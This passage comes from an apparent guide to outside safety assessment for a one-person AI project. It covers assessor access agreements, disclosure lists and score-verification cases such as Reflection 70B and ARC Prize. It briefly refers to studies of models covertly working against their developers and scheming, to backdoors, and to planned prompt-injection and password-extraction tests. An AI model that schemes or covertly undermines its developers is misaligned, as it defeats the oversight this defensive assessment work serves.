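Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo's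 project resembles AAL-2 in length and access.

Critics objected to the limits OpenAI placed on the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mother Jones argued that the assessors were not truly independent, because OpenAI can often approve their team members and has the final say on much of what they investigate. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

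OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and can follow a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. The agreements give assessors far more access than a year earlier, when most had only API access. But assessors who can speak only to approved staff don't have what would normally be called an employee's access.

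The agreements followed a dispute over how freely staff could talk to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

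OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also repeated its commitment to outside assessors. The company declined to discuss individual cases, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and an assessor who relies on interviews would learn less from frightened staff.

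A lone developer has no staff who might contradict the developer's account, so the assessor has to rely more on dated records, such as code history and old messages. If the project has one or two helpers, the developer should tell them in writing that they may speak to the assessor privately about anything.

Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI apply to a one-person project almost unchanged. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence for information from conversations with staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

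These terms are better than METR's in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, which let readers allow for that condition. An assessor of the invented project should refuse such a condition, because the developer has few secrets that could justify it and an obvious personal interest in the result.

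### Cheaper routes for one person

Several cheaper forms of outside scrutiny are open to a lone developer. Each is useful for a narrower question than "is it safe?".

Open-source test suites can show whether fine-tuning changed the base model's behaviour on known tasks. Anyone with some technical skill can make the comparison using Hawk, the platform METR has released for running large numbers of tests on AI agents. Tests run by the developer are self-assessment, and someone else must repeat them from a fresh copy for them to count as outside assessment. Public test questions may also have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores.

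Benchmark organisations, which maintain standard tests and compare systems on them, can help test a developer's claim to have built an early AGI. They include Epoch AI and ARC Prize, whose testing procedure is described two sections later. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so the organisation doesn't have to depend on fees from the developers it ranks. It can also decline to test a system that doesn't interest it. Its scores measure ability and would not settle whether the agent is safe.

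Academic reviewers can judge well whether a method makes sense and whether someone else could reproduce the result. Most points in the AIGES request are of this kind, including architectural coherence and differences from existing approaches. A lecturer might review a written design for free if it is short and interesting. The developer should ask for an opinion within the reviewer's field, since an expert in neural networks has no special authority on biological weapons.

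Releasing the system for public testing can uncover failures that nobody thought to look for, because strangers use it in ways its developer would not. But if testers don't report a particular failure, that is weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose the agent sends private data to the wrong person in one conversation out of a thousand. If volunteers hold 300 independent conversations, the chance that none of them encounters the fault is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. They would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and they would also have to recognise and report it.

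Published weights can't be recalled, so a developer who suspects a model has a dangerous ability should have someone test for it privately before publishing. The danger is smaller in the invented project, because the base model is already public. A hosted demonstration with dummy accounts would let people try the agent while the developer could still switch it off.

A bug bounty, which pays anyone who demonstrates a specified fault, suits questions about security. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes OpenAI's version, a $500,000 challenge to find scheming, launched alongside research with Apollo. The invented developer could store a fake password in the agent's notes and offer $500 to the first person who gets the agent to reveal it. A successful claim would prove that the protection fails, but an unclaimed bounty could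 mean either that the protection is good or that $500 was too little to attract anyone competent.

Suppose the invented developer has $5,000 in all. Forty hours of chip time for tests would cost $100 at the price assumed earlier, leaving $4,900 for people. At an assumed $100 an hour, that buys 49 hours of a specialist's time. The specialist should probably test the scaffold's security, to find out whether a malicious web page can make the agent send messages or reveal stored notes. Earlier assessments of the base model can't have covered this. Meanwhile, a volunteer can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

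### Payment, friends and supporters

Paying an assessor creates a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" That worry grows as an assessor depends more on one client. Brundage and colleagues therefore tighten the rules at each level. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds varied sources of income and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3, the money must come from someone other than the company under audit.

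There is no settled alternative to developers paying their assessors. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models. Some laboratories provide this access even when METR is not evaluating anything, and METR's head, Barnes, has listed it among the organisation's conflicting incentives. She also described an earlier policy that allowed some donations from laboratory employees. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

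A single developer has less commercial power than a laboratory, so an assessor who charges $4,900 for one job probably won't fear losing the client. The greater danger is an assessor who attracts many small developers by selling cheap, lenient assessments. The developer can also hire several assessors in turn and publish only the most favorable report.

A written agreement, signed before testing starts, can deal with most of this. It should set a fee that doesn't depend on the result, paid in advance or held by a third party. It should also let the assessor publish an unfavourable report and require the developer to name anyone else who has already assessed the same version. The report can then state who paid and how much. The agreement doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it prevents the developer from using money to change the result after seeing it.

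Volunteers have no fee to lose, but they can still be less independent than a paid stranger if they have a personal stake in the project. People who offer to review a lone developer's AGI for free are often friends, followers of the project or donors to it, because few others have heard of it. Some may hope for a job or a share in the company.

Assessors at large companies face a milder version of the same problem. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A friend who reviews the invented project is in that position from the start, and knows that a harsh report could hurt someone who has spent years on the work.

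A friend of the developer can still help by finding bugs, explaining unclear documentation and trying the agent on everyday tasks. A failure that a friend reports is credible because the friend had reason to overlook it. A friend's statement that the system is safe deserves much less weight, and the developer should not present it as outside assessment. If nobody else is available, the friend can write the tests and pass marks in advance, and someone with no tie to the project can run them and publish the raw results.

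## Deciding what the developer must share

Once someone has agreed to assess the project, they and the developer have to decide what the developer will share. Lists written for large laboratories are a good starting point, but they include things a one-person project has probably never had, such as statistics on its safety filters. They also leave out questions that rarely arise at a company, such as whether a friend still has a copy of last month's version on a laptop.

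### Model, information and time

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access describe how much of the model an assessor can reach. Charnock and colleagues treat model access as one of three things a developer can grant, along with information about the model and time to work.

Their definition of model access differs slightly from the one given earlier. They count fine-tuning on the assessor's own data as grey-box access. White-box access adds a full view of the activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result) and the freedom to choose the formula that fine-tuning is meant to minimise. Even black-box access may include the model's written reasoning, saved versions from partway through training, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn the filters that screen inputs and outputs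 on or off.

The information falls into four groups: the training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own tests, and the safety measures. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For its own tests, the minimum is a bare assurance. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Fuller disclosure would add the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts. An assurance is weaker evidence when it comes from a lone developer, so the assessor should ask for the complete reports and transcripts.

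The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Anthropic gave outside evaluators one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and may find only the obvious faults.

A developer can partly make up for limiting one kind of access by giving more of another. With output probabilities, the assessor needs fewer samples to get a precise result, which saves time. A developer who doesn't want to describe the training can offer deeper access to the model instead. But some faults are very hard to find from outside, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Even an assessor who has read the whole training set will struggle to find a backdoor by querying the model.

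### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into Access Levels (ALs). Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with written reasoning, saved versions, a helpful-only version and a switch for the filters | Topics covered and excluded in training; the standing instructions, tools and permissions; assurances about internal tests; safety measures and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
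| AL2 | Grey-box, with output probabilities, fine-tuning and control over how the model picks each word | Tool connections and run-time settings; detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | A breakdown of the training data; the scaffold's design; full test reports and transcripts; rules on who can reach the system | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or tools that protect secrets during white-box tests |

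The access levels describe what an assessor receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels described earlier measure how much confidence the assessor's conclusion deserves. The access levels also partly reflect what companies had been willing to allow by January 2026. For instance, AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, because Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had disclosed more. AL3, however, went beyond any access to closed models that companies had tried giving outside evaluators.

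The conditions in the last column support different levels for the invented project. An 8-billion-parameter model with a public base probably poses low systemic risk, which suggests AL1. But the developer wants to use the result to decide whether to release the model, which suggests AL3. Since copying the weights takes almost no effort, the developer may as well grant white-box access.

The project as a whole would still not reach AL3, because the developer can't break down the base model's training data and can't afford enough of a specialist's time. One specialist working full time for 20 business days would charge $16,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, and the developer can afford only 49 hours. The developer could leave the access open for a month, but that would not add any hours of work.

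A scaffold builder fits the scale even less well. They can hand over the complete scaffold, which is part of AL3, but they can't supply a helpful-only version of the rented model or switch off the provider's filters, both of which are part of AL1. For small projects, reporting the three kinds of access separately is more informative than giving a single level.

### METR's proposal of October 2026

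The Access Levels don't cover whom an assessor may talk to or what the assessor may publish. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the missing text.

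Under the redaction terms, METR could disclose in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Conditions had been stricter for a review METR published two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed all of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

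A lone developer can adopt METR's publication terms at no cost. Fast reporting matters more for a small project, because someone who changes the system every weekend may have replaced the assessed version before a slow report appears. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture is a poor model, however, because many lone developers claim that a new architecture makes their system an AGI or makes it safe, and an assessor can't check that claim without seeing the architecture.

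### Twelve things to ask for

The table below adapts the laboratory lists to one person.

| Item | Safety question it helps to answer | What stays unknown without it | What changes with the kind of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| System description and architecture | What can the system reach, and where can a person stop it? | Which parts need tests | For a written design, this is most of the evidence |
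| Base model and exact version | What could the model do before this developer changed it? | Whether a fault is new or inherited | A system trained from scratch has none |
| Training data and sources | What could it have learned, and had it seen the test questions? | Whether a high score reflects ability or memory | A fine-tuner holds only the added data; a scaffold builder usually holds none |
| Training code and settings | What behaviour did the training reward? | Whether someone else could repeat the result | A scaffold builder usually has none |
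| Scaffold code and prompts | Does a refusal come from the model or from its instructions? | How easily a user could remove the safeguard | A scaffold builder can share all of it |
| Tool permissions | What is the worst single action the agent can take? | How much damage a fault could do | A written design has only intended permissions |
| Run logs | What has the system done in ordinary use? | Faults that appear only outside tests | A written design has none |
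| Earlier test results, including failures | Did the developer pick the best result? | How many attempts lie behind a score | A written design has none |
| Known incidents | What has already gone wrong? | Whether a supposed repair works | A written design has none |
| Hardware used | Could this equipment have done the training described? | Whether there were other training runs | A scaffold builder can show the provider's bills |
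| Every copy of the weights | Who else can run the system? | Whether the developer could withdraw it | A scaffold builder lists copies of the code, stored memory and access keys |
| Plans for release | Who will use it, and for what? | Whether the tests resemble real use | Applies to all four kinds |

The developer should mark each item "supplied", "does not exist", "held by someone else" or "withheld". An assessor would worry if a laboratory had no record of incidents, but a lone developer may never have kept one. If the record does not exist, the assessor can ask what the developer remembers.

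The scaffold's prompts can change how an assessor interprets a test result. Suppose the agent refuses to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords. If the refusal comes from a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), anyone who downloads the agent can delete that line. An assessor who hasn't seen the prompt may report that the model itself is safe against this misuse.

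Failed tests matter because a developer who tries often enough will eventually get a good score by luck. Take the earlier claim that the invented system can complete 60 out of 100 office tasks. If its true chance of completing each task is one half, it will reach 60 in about 3 per cent of runs. In 20 independent runs, it has about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 60 at least once. A developer who reports only the best run may sincerely believe the claim, and assessors would need the other 19 results to discover the mistake.

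Run logs can replace some expensive testing. Volunteers would need about 3,000 conversations to be fairly sure of encountering the rare fault described earlier. If the developer has already held that many, and used the agent much as strangers will, the logs are just as likely to contain the fault. Most developers don't use their agent that way, because they know which requests it handles badly and avoid them.

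Chip rental bills give a rough check on the developer's account of the training. The fine-tuning in the invented example needs about 70 chip-hours, so a bill for 100 would fit that run plus some failed attempts. A bill for 2,000 would suggest other runs and possibly other versions of the model. Bills can't rule out hidden runs, because the developer may have rented chips from a second company.

A reviewer who has only a written design can assess only an argument. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and described their review as relatively lightweight, but that report concerned models that existed and ran. A reviewer of an unbuilt design can still check whether published research supports its assumptions, and should call the result a review of an argument.

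### Reasons for withholding, and replies

Developers have real reasons to withhold some of these items. Most of these reasons justify limiting who sees the material or what the assessor publishes, but they seldom justify withholding it from the assessor.

**Trade secrets.** Large laboratories worry that assessors will carry what they learn to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. A harder problem is that a valuable secret may also be evidence of risk. For example, a reward used in training could make a model unusually persistent and also cause it to ignore an instruction to stop.

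Charnock and colleagues recommend expiring accounts, records of which files the assessor opened, confidentiality agreements, and access to only the material the work requires, but they warn that these protections take staff time. A developer working alone should therefore work out which items are secret and protect those. In the invented project, the base model is already public and the developer plans to release the rest, so there is little reason to hide from the assessor anything that will become public. If the agent will run only on the developer's own server, the scaffold and the fine-tuning data may still be worth protecting.

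A lone developer may fear that a better-funded company will copy the work, and may reasonably doubt that a confidentiality agreement offers much protection, because enforcing it against a large company could cost more than the whole project. The best precaution is to choose an assessor who builds no competing products and to sign an agreement that allows the material to be used only for the assessment. Leaving a dated copy with a lawyer may help to show who had the idea first, but it won't prevent copying. A copier would find it easier to study a released product than to obtain the assessor's files.

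Even an honest assessor can have material stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive in either incident, but considers both near misses. Smaller assessors may well have weaker defences, so the developer should ask where the assessor will keep shared files and when it will delete them.

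The hypothetical developer's 2 billion tokens might include years of emails from people who never agreed to let a stranger read them, and the logs may also contain messages to real people. Anthropic withholds customer data from METR even when it gives METR employee-like access, so a lone developer can fairly refuse to hand over raw personal records.

The assessor still needs to know what kinds of personal data the model was trained on, because the model might repeat them to a stranger. Charnock and colleagues include controlled querying of datasets at their fullest level of disclosure. Here, the assessor could prompt the model for names, addresses and telephone numbers, and a program on the developer's computer could count how many answers match the training data. This would let the assessor measure the leakage without reading the emails. Someone other than the developer should check the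 program, since a faulty search would report zero matches even if the model were revealing personal data.

Disclosure can itself be dangerous, because test transcripts can contain information about particular pathogens or working methods for getting past a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting dangerous details that are not central to the result, and showing the most dangerous reports only to assessors with strong security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly explains that the company shares material with evaluators that it can't publish, since some of it could help malicious actors. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

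Some lone developers believe they have found a route to AGI that is too dangerous to describe to anyone. An outsider can't confirm or dismiss that belief without seeing the method. The developer could approach a government institute with secure facilities, or show one specialist only the part that the safety claim depends on. If the developer refuses both, the assessor can only report that nobody has checked the claim. A developer who thinks the method is too dangerous to show one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement also has a strong reason not to release a system that contains it.

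In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly against secrecy. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, even a trusted assessor who sees everything needs to publish more than a conclusion. A bare conclusion is a particular problem for small projects, because readers have little reason to trust an assessor they have never heard of. The report should therefore include the tests and results wherever they are safe to publish, so that others can disagree with the assessor's reading of them.

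### Disclosure in stages

A developer who doesn't yet trust the assessor can release the material in stages, and the *AIGES* listing sets out six steps for doing this. The developer promises reviewers only a high-level description at first, and holds back source code, credentials, internal infrastructure and sensitive details. The table shows what a reviewer could learn at each step.

| Step in the AIGES process | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer can answer | What remains open |
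|---|---|---|---|
| Initial contact | A high-level description | Is this within my field? | Whether the system works or is dangerous |
| Reviewer qualification | A discussion of the reviewer's expertise and the purpose of the review | What would count as an answer, and what would it cost? | As before |
| Confidentiality agreement | Terms to sign | May I publish an unfavourable result? | As before |
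| Controlled technical package | Whatever the developer considers necessary | Is the design coherent and new? Which risks does it suggest? | Whether the running system matches the description |
| Independent verification | A chance to test the evidence | Can I reproduce the claimed results? How does the system fail? | Anything the package left out |
| Review findings | Nothing new | What are the strengths, gaps and risks? | How much outsiders will learn |

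Staging the disclosure protects the reviewer's time as well as the developer's secrets, because either side can stop early. But the AIGES process requires the reviewer to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing any substantive information. The reviewer therefore can't tell before signing whether the package will be enough for an assessment, or whether it overlaps with their own research. An overlap could leave them unable to publish work they had already begun.

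The developer could avoid both problems by sharing, before anyone signs, a few facts that reveal no invention. For AIGES, these would include the name of any base model, the tools the system can use, whether "self-correction" changes its code or weights, and a table of contents for the technical package. A reviewer could then name the missing items and quote a realistic price.

The technical package is limited to "only the information necessary for independent evaluation". This limit is sensible if the reviewer helps decide what is necessary. If the developer decides alone, they could in good faith leave out the logs of failed runs because they consider them irrelevant. The agreement should let the reviewer ask for more information at any stage and report every refusal.

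The listing doesn't specify whether reviewers may publish their findings. METR's early work shows why they should settle this before signing. METR ran its pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings outside the laboratories. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to regard either model as audited. If only people bound by a confidentiality agreement can see the evidence for AIGES, everyone else has to trust the reviewer's conclusions without being able to check them.

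Anthropic also grants access in stages, but the right to publish grows with the access. At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate. That reason is weak for a one-person project, where there is much less to learn and the review may be the only one. The developer can correct factual errors in a draft without being able to block it.

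### An information request for the invented project

Under the earlier plan, a paid specialist tests the scaffold's security while a volunteer compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Reading leaves the specialist less time for testing, so the request to the developer prioritizes what those two jobs need.

We ask the developer to mark each item "supplied", "does not exist", "held by someone else" or "withheld", and to give a reason for anything it withholds. The report will list the withheld items and explain how their absence limits its conclusions.

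**Essential: testing cannot start without these**

1. A two-page description of the system, with a diagram that shows every point at which a person can stop the agent.
2. The exact name and version of the base model, with the place you downloaded it from.
3. The fine-tuned weights (about 16 gigabytes) and the date you finished training them.
4. The complete scaffold code, including every prompt.
5. A list of the tools, what each can do without your approval, and which accounts it uses. Please replace real accounts and passwords with dummy ones.
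6. Every incident you remember in which the agent did something you did not intend, even if you think you have repaired the cause.
7. Every place where a copy of the weights exists, and everyone who can reach it.
8. Your release plan: who will use the agent, whether they will download it or use it on your server, and what you intend to claim about it.

**Useful: these could change the tests or strengthen the findings**

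9. The sources of the 2 billion fine-tuning tokens, the kinds of personal data they contain, and a way to search them on your computer.
10. The training code, settings and training logs.
11. The agent's run logs from the past 30 days, with other people's private details removed.
12. All earlier test results, including failures and the number of attempts.
13. A list of the hardware you used, with rental bills for the chips.
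14. The names of any helpers, and your written permission for them to speak to us privately.

**Optional: send these only if they are easy to find**

15. Saved versions of the model from partway through fine-tuning.
16. Notes on designs you tried and abandoned.
17. Earlier outside reviews of the base model that you know about.

Please do not send live passwords, unredacted messages from other people, or business plans unrelated to the release.

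## Confirming that the system tested is the system claimed

After the developer shares the files and before any safety testing, the assessor has to confirm that the files belong to the system the developer describes, because a test result applies only to the system that produced it. If the developer's website forwards requests to a leading company's model, a test showing that the agent refuses to write phishing emails has measured that company's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that resell access to well-known models, warns that safety measurements taken through an unverified endpoint (an address where a model receives requests) may describe a different model from the one named.

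A result is just as worthless if a hidden person wrote some of the answers or the system memorised them from a published test. This can happen without dishonesty. A lone developer can upload the wrong folder, forget that a demonstration switches to a rented model when the local one is slow, or leave test questions in the training data.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up OthersideAI, released the model Reflection 70B on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to VentureBeat (2024), he called it "the world's top open-source model". He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic data from Glaive AI, a company in which he had invested. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) noted that Shumer appeared to have handled the training personally.

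On 7 September the testing company Artificial Analysis reported results far below Shumer's claims, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024). The released weights did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed the upload, saying that the published files mixed several models and that his own hosted copy performed better.

Shumer then gave a few testers access to a model through a private API. Artificial Analysis found it impressive, though not as good as he had first claimed. It added that "we were not able to independently verify exactly what we were testing", in a statement that a Hugging Face user, Enigrand, reposted under the title *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. Shumer's side later uploaded new weights, which again did significantly worse than the private API.

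Meanwhile, users found replies suggesting that the API sometimes passed requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 8 September one of them publicly accused Shumer of fraud. Shumer apologised on 10 September. The same day, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, said he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer or explain why some replies called the model a variant of Claude.

Chaudhary published a fuller account in early October. VentureBeat reported that he blamed a bug in the evaluation code for inflating some scores. His corrected score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was 70.8 per cent, down from 79.7. He denied using Claude's API, and said that the private API had run on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers. He also released weights, training data and code so that others could check the results. Shumer acknowledged that the model had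 not reached the scores first reported.

The evidence shows that the released weights fell short of the claims and that the private API outperformed those weights, but it does not show what was running behind the API. Some sceptics suggested that Chaudhary could have used the intervening month to train a new model that reproduced the odd replies. The version history of Glaive AI's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* (2024) cannot settle this, because the entry it shows dates from 19 September, two weeks after the launch. If Shumer had published a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of the hosted weights on 5 September, anyone could have checked whether the later files matched. If Chaudhary's account is right, Shumer could not have confirmed what the API was running either, so an assessor should always ask who operates the server.

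### How ARC Prize verifies outside submissions

ARC Prize is a non-profit that maintains ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize verifies some scores itself because developers use different data and prompts in their own tests, which makes the scores they report hard to compare.

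ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* offers a route for small projects:

1. The developer posts the system on a community leaderboard, where it gets a light review. ARC Prize's board picks a few exceptional entries to verify and may consult a panel of academics.
2. The developer publishes the full solution, because downloadable weights alone are not enough. The system may call outside APIs, but only ones that anyone can buy access to.
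3. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it follows the rules, keeps no sensitive data and contacts no unknown service.
4. ARC Prize opens the developer's notebook (a document that contains runnable code), swaps in hidden tasks and runs it with its own account keys. The run must finish within 12 hours, cost no more than $10,000 and need no manual help.
5. ARC Prize compares the hidden-task score with the score on public tasks. It accepts a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.
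6. ARC Prize publishes the result, and the developer may display a badge beside the verified score. If ARC Prize later finds manipulation, it can remove the score, announce that it has done so and ban the developer.

The hidden tasks are called "semi-private" because systems that use a model rented from an outside company send the tasks to that company. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep any data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. When it tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay.

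Hidden tasks don't rule out every kind of preparation. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025) noticed that the model matched numbers to the correct ARC colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize inferred that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. This may have helped the model with hidden tasks similar to the public ones, but ARC Prize could not tell by how much.

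An assessor of the invented project can use most of this procedure even if ARC Prize isn't interested. Step 4 is the most useful part, because a developer who isn't present can't choose the questions, restart a bad run or type an answer.

### A real score with a doubtful explanation

In June 2025 Sapient, a research laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Sapient reported that the model scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters, and credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details.

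ARC Prize ran HRM on hidden tasks and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, in a run that took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. The score was nine points lower than on the public tasks. That drop was at the high end of what ARC Prize considered normal, but a system that had only memorised the public tasks would probably have scored 10 per cent or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 per cent.

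ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Replacing the two-module design with an ordinary transformer (the standard architecture for language models) of the same size lowered the score by only about five points, although nobody had tuned the replacement. HRM also feeds its draft answer back into itself and revises it. This feature was less advertised but mattered more, as allowing one revision instead of none raised the score by 13 points.

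Most of the remaining performance came from training on the example grids of the tasks HRM was later tested on. When ARC Prize removed all the other training tasks, the score on public tasks fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. The training never included the test answers, so this was not cheating. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a code and can't attempt one whose code was absent from its training, which seriously limits its use as a general reasoner.

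Other work supports the finding about the architecture. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies as showing that the two modules are not the main reason for HRM's performance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later single-network model with 7 million parameters scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. An assessor who had confirmed only HRM's score might have appeared to confirm the advertised explanation for it too.

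### Johan Land's verified result

A single developer can achieve a leading result by building on other companies' models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land submitted as an independent researcher on 15 December 2025. On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, then the highest on its leaderboard, at $38.99 per task.

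Land did not train a model. His scaffold collects up to 29 proposed answers per task: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 Preview and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some come from text prompts, some from pictures of the grids and some from programs that the models write. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the proposals with their reasoning and choose two final answers, since the test allows two attempts.

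GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 per task. The scaffold therefore added 20 points at about 20 times the cost, and some of the gain may have come just from making more attempts. In Land's own run on public tasks, his method of choosing answers solved seven more of the 167 test grids than picking the most common answer would have.

The system that ARC Prize verified also differed slightly from the one Land had tested. To protect the hidden tasks, ARC Prize used an OpenAI setting that retains no data. This disabled tool calls, so the models could write programs but not run and correct them. Land's public score was 76.1 per cent, and the gap of 3.2 points between it and the verified score is just outside the tolerance in ARC Prize's current policy. He suggests that the loss of tool calls, unreliable API service and the move to unseen tasks together explain the gap. An assessor who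 changes a system to make testing safer should report the change in the same way.

The 120 hidden tasks cost about $4,680 at $38.99 each, almost all of the hypothetical developer's $5,000. ARC Prize's verification fund reimburses up to $2,500 for a new high score. The lead was short-lived, as a single model had scored 90.4 per cent by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Five checks an assessor can run

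Each of these checks rules out some kinds of mistake or deception and misses others, so an assessor usually needs several of them.

| Check | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights and code | Changes to the files between handover, testing and release | Different files running behind the developer's website |
| Rebuild on the assessor's machine | Undisclosed parts or manual help on the developer's machine | Remote services that the code contacts |
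| Network isolation | A remote model or person supplying answers | Answers stored in the weights or files |
| Statistical comparison of two endpoints | Frequent use of a clearly different model | Rare substitution, or a closely related model |
| Fresh test items | Memorised answers to published questions | A hidden model or person |

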